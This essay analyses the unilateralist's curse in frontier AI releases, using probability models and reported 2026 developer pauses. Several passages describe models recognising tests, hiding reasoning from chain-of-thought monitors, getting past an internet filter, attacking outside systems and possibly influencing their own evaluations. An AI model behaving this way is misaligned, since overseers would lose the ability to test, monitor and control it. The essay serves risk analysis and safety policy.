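When many people can each take a step alone, the one who most underestimates the harm decides for the rest, even if they all want what is best for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse and illustrates it with the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In 1859 a wealthy grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two European rabbits, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same, but one person's decision was enough for the rabbits to multiply and destroy large areas of farmland.

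In their model, going ahead has a true value $V^*$, which is negative if the step is harmful. Each of $N$ developers estimates this value with an independent random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Let $F(x)$ be the chance that an error is no larger than $x$. One developer then wrongly goes ahead with probability $p = 1 - F(-V^*)$, and the chance that at least one of them does is

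$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^N.$$

Suppose each developer has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe. With five developers, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%. With ten, it is 65%. For five developers to keep that chance below 1%, each could be wrong only about once in 500 judgments.

Even if developers' estimates of a system's safety are right on average, a dangerous system can still be released, because the developer with the highest estimate can release it alone. Auctions have the same problem, since the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

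The risk is higher still if developers also lean towards optimism. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, treats this as a separate problem, because optimism can mislead even a developer acting alone. If errors follow a normal distribution and every developer's estimate is too high by half a standard deviation, each developer's chance of a mistake rises from 10% to 22%, and the chance that at least one of five makes a mistake rises from 41% to 71%. There is some reason to expect such optimism, because people who think frontier AI is too dangerous to build are unlikely to be running companies that build it. Häggström also suspects that these companies have a macho "we can handle it" culture, though he admits that speculating about other people's psychology is fraught.

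The model assumes that a step has the same value whoever takes it. That is roughly true of publishing the weights of an AI system with a given ability. It is less true when companies judge their own systems, because one may be safe when another isn't. But the same arithmetic applies if five companies each have a dangerous system and each must judge its own.

### When developers make the same mistake

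Real developers' errors aren't independent, because developers hire from the same universities, read the same papers and often run the same tests. Suppose each developer has a 10% chance of error, including a 5% chance that a flaw in a standard test leads all of them to err together. The chance that at least one of five errs is then 28%, compared with 41% if their errors were independent. With ten developers, it is 45% instead of 65%. If every error came from the shared flaw, the chance would be 10% for any number of developers.

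This makes a unanimous mistake much more likely. If their errors were independent, all five developers would be wrong about one time in 100,000, but with the partly shared flaw they would all be wrong about one time in 20. When only one developer is wrong, the other four can object, warn the government or refuse to follow, but when all five are wrong, nobody in the industry has a reason to raise the alarm. The outsiders in the objection then lose some of their best-informed sources.

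Experts have misjudged AI together before. Bengio writes that before ChatGPT, most AI researchers, himself included, expected its abilities to be decades away.

Testing can also build in shared errors. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* examines Anthropic's published safety assessment of that model and notes that the AI evaluators came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may only reflect a shared assumption. The essay concludes that some of Anthropic's verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

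### Remedies, and what they cost

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which anyone who can act alone becomes less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. Developers could share their evidence before deciding. If they still disagreed, they could vote or let one of them decide for the group. The table applies these methods to five developers who each have a 10% chance of being wrong.

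| How the developers decide | Dangerous model gets through, independent errors | Dangerous model gets through, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts alone | 41% | 28% |
| One, picked arbitrarily, decides for all | 10% | 10% |
| Majority vote | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| Average of all five estimates | 0.2% | 5.0% |

(The last row assumes normally distributed errors.) Cooperation nearly eliminates the mistakes developers make separately but does nothing about the flaw they share.

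Developers who can't communicate could still protect themselves if each asked, "If I'm the only one who thinks this is safe, is it?" rather than "Does this look safe to me?" In one version of the model, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of four agents should act only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. When the true value is one standard deviation below zero, this rule cuts the chance that somebody goes ahead from about 50% to 9%. But it also makes worthwhile projects less likely to go ahead. When the true value is half a standard deviation above zero, the chance falls from 99% to 77%.

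In 1974 American microbiologists decided as a group to suspend recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety, and the moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar the following February produced guidelines. AI companies would find this harder, since the evidence they'd need to share might reveal trade secrets or help someone build a weapon. A vote among the companies would also leave out people who had judged the work too dangerous and never started. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem and consider widening the vote to everyone the decision affects.

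This much caution could also block good projects, and clearly would if every developer had a veto. If each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a good project harmful, at least one would veto it 41% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and recommend deferring to the group instead of its most worried member.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that deferring to the group would be a mistake in most areas. It lists people who did great good by defying the consensus or the authorities around them, including Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and the physician Ignaz Semmelweis. Bostrom and colleagues concede in their 2016 paper that their principle might not have improved history. They consider Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access would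 presumably have voted against it. They answer that people may remember the successes of lone rebels better than their failures, and that a vote including the public might have supported Ellsberg. That last reply matters for AI because the objection relies partly on employees who speak out, and a rule requiring them to defer to their colleagues would weaken that safeguard in order to strengthen another.

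The harm from a misjudgment seems to depend on whether anything can catch it later. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, describes a researcher whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should pass it on, because many later stages of drug development exist to find such problems. Armstrong thinks institutions often manage the curse this way, and that the curse matters most for rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies. He places future AI in all three groups. Since then, governments have begun to regulate frontier AI, but most of their rules still let developers decide whether to release a model.

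### What tests before release can miss

Developers know that they can misjudge a model, so they test it. They publish the results in a system card, a document released alongside the new model. In it, they are often frank about how much the tests leave uncertain.

Lack of time can lead even careful developers to misjudge a model's danger. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was evaluating it, and acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model could influence its own tests. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi quotes the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who was alarmed by this. Zvi agreed with the decision to release the model but wrote that Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and wasn't on track to judge Opus 5 reliably.

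Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, released in July, says the company may skip expensive studies for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. These studies include uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous. Skipping them is a sensible way to save limited time, as long as the cheaper tests have correctly shown that the model is behind the frontier.

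Some failures are also too rare for a test to find. While monitoring internal use of Opus 5, Anthropic caught the model trying to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. Anthropic says the model was trying to finish its users' tasks and had no independent goal. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10,000 uses. A developer who ran 1,000 tests would have a 90% chance of missing it, and would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it. A model that handled ten million requests a day would fail this way about a thousand times a day.

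Those figures assume that the tests resemble real use. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026), complex systems researcher Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's in London points out that testing agents one at a time can't always predict how they will behave in a group, and that the size of the group can change the outcome. He cites the OpenAI agents' coordinated attack on Hugging Face as a reason for concern.

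A model may also have abilities that its testers fail to find. Häggström notes that people kept discovering new abilities in frontier models for many months after release, at least since GPT-4 in 2023. Testers have weeks and a fixed set of methods, while users have years and can share what works. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi makes a related complaint about the biology tests that Anthropic used to argue that Opus 5 was weaker than its most capable models. Opus 5 failed some experiments partly because it wasted time checking its own work and made tasks too elaborate. Zvi doubts that a smart user would let this happen without giving it better instructions. If he's right, the tests underestimated what a determined user could get from Opus 5.

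### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It can make test results misleading, because a model may behave better when it detects a test than it does elsewhere.

Anthropic reports "significant" rates of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5, which the model doesn't always put into words. It also found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Researchers can look for unspoken awareness in a model's internal activity. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that such evidence suggested that in about 29% of behavioural audit transcripts, the model privately considered whether it was being tested.

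A test result can be accurate even if the model suspects it is being tested, since it may behave the same way regardless. But suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real situations and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 29% of tests, and those tests are otherwise like the rest, testers will see misbehaviour in 1.4% of tests, which is fairly close to the true rate. If it recognises 95%, they will see misbehaviour in only 0.1% and might conclude that the model is 20 times safer than it is. Even at 29%, the distortion could be large if the model mostly recognises tests of its most dangerous behaviour.

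Developers can partly check for this by reading a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes while solving a problem, but that check is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. The model's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

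OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Astra's evasion makes this result harder to interpret, because flags count only the misbehaviour that monitors catch. If monitors caught 90% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 45% of Astra's, flags would halve with no improvement in behaviour. A drop in detection that large seems unlikely in ordinary work, since OpenAI found the evasion largely in tests that asked for it, and its other evaluations also favoured Astra. But OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought.

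Outside experts worried more about the precedent. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes their alarm at Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more reasoning without writing it down. They feared that other companies would take the technique further until people couldn't read the models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might. This is the unilateralist's curse again, since only one company has to decide that unreadable reasoning is an acceptable risk.

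### Two nuclear calculations

Scientists have faced this kind of decision before. During the Manhattan Project, some physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Most thought it very unlikely, but three of them examined the problem more closely. A reaction could spread through the air only if fusing nitrogen nuclei released energy faster than the hot gas radiated it away, and they calculated that this would never happen.

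They were right that the atmosphere would not ignite, as the Trinity test showed in July 1945. But Häggström points out that their 1946 report ends by saying that the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental support, which made further work "highly desirable". He finds OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 eerily similar. OpenAI judged that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating itself and gathering resources, called for more research, and released it.

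On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. Most of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-7, which they had assumed would contribute almost nothing. Instead, when very fast neutrons hit the lithium-7, it produced tritium, which fed the fusion reaction. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of the boat's crew died later that year.

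Some of the best physicists in the world worked on both problems. In the Bravo case they went wrong because of an assumption that nobody thought to doubt, and checking the arithmetic again wouldn't have revealed it. An estimate of risk therefore has to include the chance that the argument behind it is mistaken. If the argument gives a risk $r$, has a chance $e$ of being wrong, and the risk is $r'$ when it is wrong, the total is

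$$(1 - e)\,r + e\,r'.$$

Suppose a safety analysis puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake, and the risk in that case is 1%, the total risk is about 11 in a million. Nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake, so refining the original calculation would barely change that total.

Two cases can't show how often experts misjudge a danger, and these two are famous because so much depended on them. Bravo was also a mistake about the size of an expected explosion, which was limited by the amount of fuel in the bomb, whereas a wrong answer before Trinity could have killed everyone.

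AI developers have one advantage over the physicists, because a bomb goes off once, while a developer can study a model for months, try weaker versions first and often switch it off. But the physicists had well-tested theories and could write down the equation that mattered, whereas nobody has an equation for whether a model will turn against its developers. A model may also behave differently when it is being tested, which lithium-7 did not. The comparison supports the claim that excellent, careful people can be confidently wrong about a new technology, but it can't be used to estimate how likely AI developers are to be wrong.

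### Staged release and safety margins

A defender of the objection can accept all this and reply that careful developers plan for their own mistakes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists careful deployment in stages as one way to gain greater assurance against severe harm. A developer might begin with a few users and simple tasks, then expand as evidence accumulates. An error at an early stage would do limited damage and show the developer what to fix.

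This reply also shows a weakness in calculations that treat the risk from each release as independent, including the earlier estimate of a 33% chance of at least one failure in 20 occasions. *Safety Cases* (2024) warns against calculating the risk from AI systems within a company this way, because developers who see a failed attempt at something catastrophic will react. They might, for example, withdraw all their systems until they had a new argument that the systems were safe.

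How much this helps depends on whether they see the failed attempts. Suppose each dangerous attempt succeeds with probability $c$, and the developer notices a failed one with probability $v$ and then fixes the problem completely. If attempts would otherwise continue, the chance that a catastrophe comes before the first warning is

$$\frac{c}{c + (1-c)\,v}.$$

If one attempt in ten would succeed and the developer notices every failure, the risk that an attempt succeeds is 10%, however many attempts might have followed. If the developer notices half the failures, the risk is 18%, and if it notices one in ten, the risk is 53%. Staged release is therefore much less useful when a model's reasoning is hard to monitor.

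Safety margins are another way to allow for error. Anthropic finds it hard to be fully confident about whether a model could significantly help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, so it treats Opus 5 as if it could and applies the matching safeguards. If those safeguards work, a mistake about the model's abilities matters less. A mistake would matter more at the more severe threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapons. Anthropic decided that Opus 5 falls short of that threshold, partly by comparing it with Mythos 5.

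A safety margin fails when the error exceeds it. If the Bravo planners had prepared for twice the expected yield, their margin would still have been too small. Three times would have been enough, but they had no way of knowing that beforehand. AI developers have the same difficulty when a new training method produces an unexpectedly large jump in ability.

Staged deployment fails when the first serious mistake is irreversible, as it may be if a developer publishes a model's weights or a system copies itself out of the company. It can also fail against a deceptive model. Google DeepMind's paper presents staged deployment as a defence against what it calls mistakes, in which the AI system doesn't know that it is causing harm the developer didn't intend. A system that did know could behave well until a later stage, and each successful stage would make its developer more confident.

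A developer can require a model to pass a check before anyone uses it, even inside the company, as OpenAI now does with an alignment evaluation for Astra and similar models. But the developer then has to make its first decision about the model when it has the least evidence of how the model behaves in real work.

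## What developers have done when they saw danger

Before 2026, there was little evidence of how frontier developers behave when their own tests alarm them. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* described OpenAI's decision to slow work on Astra in August 2026 as one of the first times a developer had publicly held back a model for security reasons. By early December, there were enough cases to compare.

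Companies announced nearly all of these decisions themselves. A developer that saw a danger and quietly carried on would have had no reason to tell anyone, so the cases can't show how often developers go ahead and can't replace the invented one-in-ten chance in the opening calculation. They are better evidence of what makes a developer stop, how long it stops and what it is prepared to lose.

### Models kept from the public

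In 2019 OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2, an early text generator, to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released only a smaller version at first and larger ones in steps that year, according to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a post on the software engineer's blog Tech Trenches. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, argued publicly for waiting, and Amodei had led the team that built the model. OpenAI published the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The company had little to lose by waiting, because it had no commercial product at the time.

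Anthropic had much more to lose when it announced in April 2026 that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. The model had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser, and Zvi, in *AI #163*, thought that releasing it immediately would probably "break the internet". Anthropic instead gave about forty companies access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could repair the world's most important software before attackers had a similar tool.

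Amodei later said the hold lasted from February to June. In an October post quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, he wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is the best single case for the objection. Anthropic held back a valuable model for about four months because of its own test results, without an accident forcing it to do so.

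Anthropic limited access to Mythos, but an unauthorised group got in on the day of the announcement by using a contractor's access. Sharing a system with forty companies exposes it to far fewer people than a public release, but a mistake by any one company could still let an outsider in. If each had an independent 2% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is about 55%.

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026)). OpenAI was worried about loss of control more than misuse, because in internal tests the model didn't reliably keep to what the company had authorised it to do. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier, so OpenAI gave up an obvious way to respond to a rival's new product.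 It could still sell GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old.

(Anthropic's suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June doesn't belong with these cases, because the government ordered it.)

### Pauses in training

The break-in at Hugging Face in July led to OpenAI's first large pause. OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then restored a more limited way of running code and reviewed each piece of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks by trial and error and receives a reward for succeeding. This can teach it to cheat or break rules if doing so also earns the reward.

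OpenAI had another reason to slow down. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, it said it couldn't rule out that its model Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of risk in its safety framework. OpenAI paused all work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the research group Palisade Research, thought OpenAI should have done this sooner after the break-in, according to Techlusive's *Why OpenAI paused work on Astra AI model after internal cybersecurity tests* (2026). By then, OpenAI had known for more than two weeks that its own agents were probably responsible for the break-in, though it says Astra wasn't one of the models involved.

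On 18 August, OpenAI described the two-week pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* and said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It restarted that run ten days later.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new security standards took substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays to research. The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This rule is useful because researchers with a deadline would otherwise be tempted to carry on until someone proved the alert was real.

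OpenAI also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key part in the attack, according to Fortune (2026). This is the closest any developer is known to have come to abandoning a dangerous model altogether, but OpenAI never publicly named the model, and outsiders can't tell how valuable it was.

At the end of August, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks, after its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Nolan (2026) compares the two companies' responses in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April. It then cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters and built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test and alerts a person.

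Nolan notes that the pauses came soon after more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow frontier development. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon wondered whether the letter had worked, and added, "Next time let's do it proactively". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of each company deciding separately. He thought the companies still lacked serious controls to prevent another incident.

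Events soon supported Adler. OpenAI said that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards.

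Shah had predicted that developers would notice small failures, respond to them and fix the cause. OpenAI did notice and respond, twice in about two months. But the September incident came about three weeks after it restarted its largest run under the new controls, which suggests that OpenAI ended the August pause before it could contain its agents reliably.

### Anthropic's delay without an accident

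On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, from November to January. He said no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay is at least six weeks, and that Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

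Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring. They found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems. Many may have been minor, but Anthropic had presumably been building frontier models for some time with a good number of them unfixed. The company also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused general releases of new ones until it gets better at detecting misuse. Together these measures cover training and internal use as well as release, as they must to support the broader version of the objection.

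The blog Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the pause had happened, since outsiders never saw the original schedule and won't see when pretraining starts. The best evidence is the document Anthropic filed with American regulators on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. In it, the company told investors that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. A false statement in the filing could have serious legal consequences, so the blog accepts that Anthropic did change its schedule in some way.

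The filing warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic down relative to its competitors and cost it revenue. Anthropic's shares rose by 7 or 8% on the morning Amodei published his essay, but the rise is poor evidence of whether investors were worried about the delay. They had been able to read about it for five weeks, and index funds had to buy the stock that day.

Rivals kept releasing models while Anthropic delayed its next one. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and said the last ranked first on an index of coding agents. Anthropic itself released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, so customers could buy new models from both companies during the delay.

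### Fourteen days or ninety

Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified government agency could extend. He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear chain reaction from running away.

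The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless at how short the 14 days were. He supposes that Anthropic could no longer stop its AI after six more generations of Claude. Six waits would add only 84 days, even if all progress ceased during each one. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he wants the car to stop. He had thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but now thinks 85 would be more accurate.

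His 84 days is an upper limit, because progress doesn't cease during the wait. Researchers can go on using the previous model. Suppose the new model would let them work $s$ times as fast as the old one does. In a wait of $w$ days they complete work that the new model would have helped them finish in $w/s$ days, so the wait really costs them

$$w\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right).$$

| Speed of research with the new model, compared with the old one | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
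|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.3 days | 5.5 days | 8 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 12.6 days | 54 days | 81 days |

METR, which had staff inside Anthropic from August to October, found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. Several generations of models contributed to this effect, so each new model probably adds less. A 14-day wait may therefore currently set Anthropic back by only a few days of progress each time.

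The table also offers some support for Amodei's comparison. A waiting period delays development only a little when each model is slightly better than the last, but by nearly the full length of the wait when a new model is vastly better, which is when people would most want to slow down. The wait also gives staff time to examine a model before it can influence its successor. Two weeks isn't long for that, because hidden faults are hard to find in a model that may recognise its tests.

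Anthropic also decides for itself which work counts as safety research. For example, a project that makes a model better at following complicated instructions could be called alignment or capability work. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge such cases. Tech Trenches replies that Amodei's essay doesn't mention anyone who will check the 14 days or publish a log of what the new model did during them.

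Häggström's main complaint is that Amodei considers 60 to 90 days necessary but won't adopt them unless competitors must do the same. Anthropic's position makes commercial sense and is what the race argument predicts. It also means that Amodei, the company's chief executive, regards its voluntary precaution as a fraction of what the danger requires.

### Releasing a model rated Critical

On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, a higher rating than it had given any previous model, and it began releasing the model two days later. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

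The decision was less hasty than the two days suggest, because OpenAI had treated Astra as possibly Critical since 7 August and so had nearly four weeks to prepare. It also reserved Astra's most powerful cyber tools for a small group. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards were meant to stop the model from taking unauthorised actions as well as to stop people from misusing it. OpenAI adopted these safeguards even though it warned that they would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

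OpenAI released Astra despite its Critical rating, the highest possible danger rating, but added protections first. OpenAI's framework lets the company decide whether safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI judged that Astra's "sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm", in the words of Financial Express' *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold*.

OpenAI itself judged whether the protections were adequate. Two weeks before the release, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved the central team that assessed its models for catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for each kind of risk report to its head of safety (ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026)). In OpenAI's favour, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra later the same month, so its process can evidently stop a release, at least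 of an upgrade to a model already on sale.

### Promises that allow for rivals

Confidence that developers would stop used to rest largely on written promises, and Anthropic's was the most explicit. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training of more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic now commits to delaying a dangerous model only while it has a significant lead, and it can resume sooner if it has a strong argument that the risk is contained.

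Anthropic argued that a careful developer which stopped alone could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that stopped could no longer do useful safety research on the most advanced models. Under its policy, Anthropic now promises to hold back only while it has a lead. This closely resembles the leader's behaviour in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, in which a team can be only as cautious as its lead allows.

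A defender of Anthropic can say that an honest policy is better than one the company would break under pressure, and that its conduct didn't obviously get worse. By Amodei's dates, Anthropic began holding Mythos back in the same month it dropped the promise. The change mainly made Anthropic less predictable. Before February 2026, outsiders could at least accuse Anthropic of breaking its word if it trained a model it couldn't make safe.

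Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy already said that it might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has included a similar clause, under which OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

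These clauses make more sense for misuse than for loss of control. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from one company's model, a second unprotected model may not help them much more. But a second misaligned system adds a separate danger. If two systems each have an independent 5% chance of escaping their developers' control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 10%, almost double the risk from one system.

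California's new disclosure law could have made such promises firmer. But Anthropic wrote a separate safety framework for the law that is weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, quoted in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, complains that this framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

OpenAI made a new promise on 30 November, the day of Amodei's essay. It said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier developer to commit to the same. As Tech Trenches points out, the statement contains no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body. The commitment would be easy to keep if loss of control came with a clear warning, but a company that was unsure whether it would lose control could continue building and still believe it was keeping its promise.

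### How companies score on their commitments

Case studies favour the companies that make news. Jennifer Wang and colleagues were more systematic in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which examined 16 companies that had signed eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, starting in July 2023. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities before release, sharing information about risks and protecting unreleased model weights. Wang and colleagues wrote a detailed rubric for each commitment and scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed.

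OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Scores based on public information can be unfair to a company that does good work but says little about it, and secrecy about security is often sensible. Still, the companies had made these promises at a ceremony with the president, and most gave the public no way to tell whether they had kept this one. Anthropic decided in late 2026 to delay a model, partly to protect its weights, which suggests that even a leading company still had a lot of security work to do.

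The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, publishes an AI Safety Index that covers more than the White House commitments. For the December 2025 edition, it gathered evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. A panel of independent experts then graded eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek each got a D, and Alibaba Cloud got a D−.

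No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI at least as capable as people. The grades depend on the panel's judgment, and experts who thought the danger remote might have graded more generously. The grades also predate all the pauses and withheld models of 2026 described above, which would probably have raised a few of them. The index also shows how much companies differ. OpenAI and Anthropic, which supplied most of the examples of restraint in 2026, were already among the highest scorers. The objection succeeds only if the lowest-scoring developers hold back as well.

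### Were the sacrifices large enough?

The record can support a generous reading, in which companies give up substantial money and time for safety, or a cynical one, in which they pause briefly after an embarrassment but never long enough to fall behind competitors.

Amodei defends the generous reading by listing sacrifices Anthropic has made, including the delay of Mythos, aggressive filtering against biological misuse, the dispute with the Pentagon, and the refusal to sell to companies based in China. Zvi accepts that these were large sacrifices, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them. Calvin lists choices that point the other way, including deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the dropped promise to pause. The two lists are compatible, because a company can make expensive sacrifices for safety while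 spending far more on moving faster.

The claim that companies pause only after incidents is partly right. OpenAI's pauses in August and September and Anthropic's in August all followed incidents, though early evidence about Astra also contributed to OpenAI's August pause. But Anthropic withheld Mythos, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, because of test results. Before Anthropic's delay in November, developers had mostly responded to test results when deciding about release and to incidents when deciding about training. This is worrying if the main danger is loss of control, which can happen before anyone considers a release.

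All the pauses with known lengths were also short, at least compared with what the people who ordered them say would help. In a September essay, described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Six weeks is about a ninth of one year, but he calls it "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay can therefore set a company back against its competitors and still be much too short for safety.

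It's harder to tell whether companies always stay within their lead. By Amodei's estimate, Anthropic's four months with Mythos used up much of its lead, but not all of it. In late September, OpenAI stopped training and shelved a model just after a rival had released a new one, which fits the cynical reading less well. A company that cared only about its position would have been tempted to do the opposite. But the press and governments were watching OpenAI closely, and another incident might have hurt it more than the delay.

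A decisive case would be a developer giving up its place at the frontier for a year or more over a danger that outsiders didn't know about. No recorded case comes close. This doesn't prove that developers would refuse, because no company has said publicly that it faced such a choice. But the objection relies on them to choose correctly, and so far companies have given up only weeks or months.

### Stopping alone

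Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He worries about authoritarian states, and he also argues that AI has great benefits and that it's possible to build it safely.

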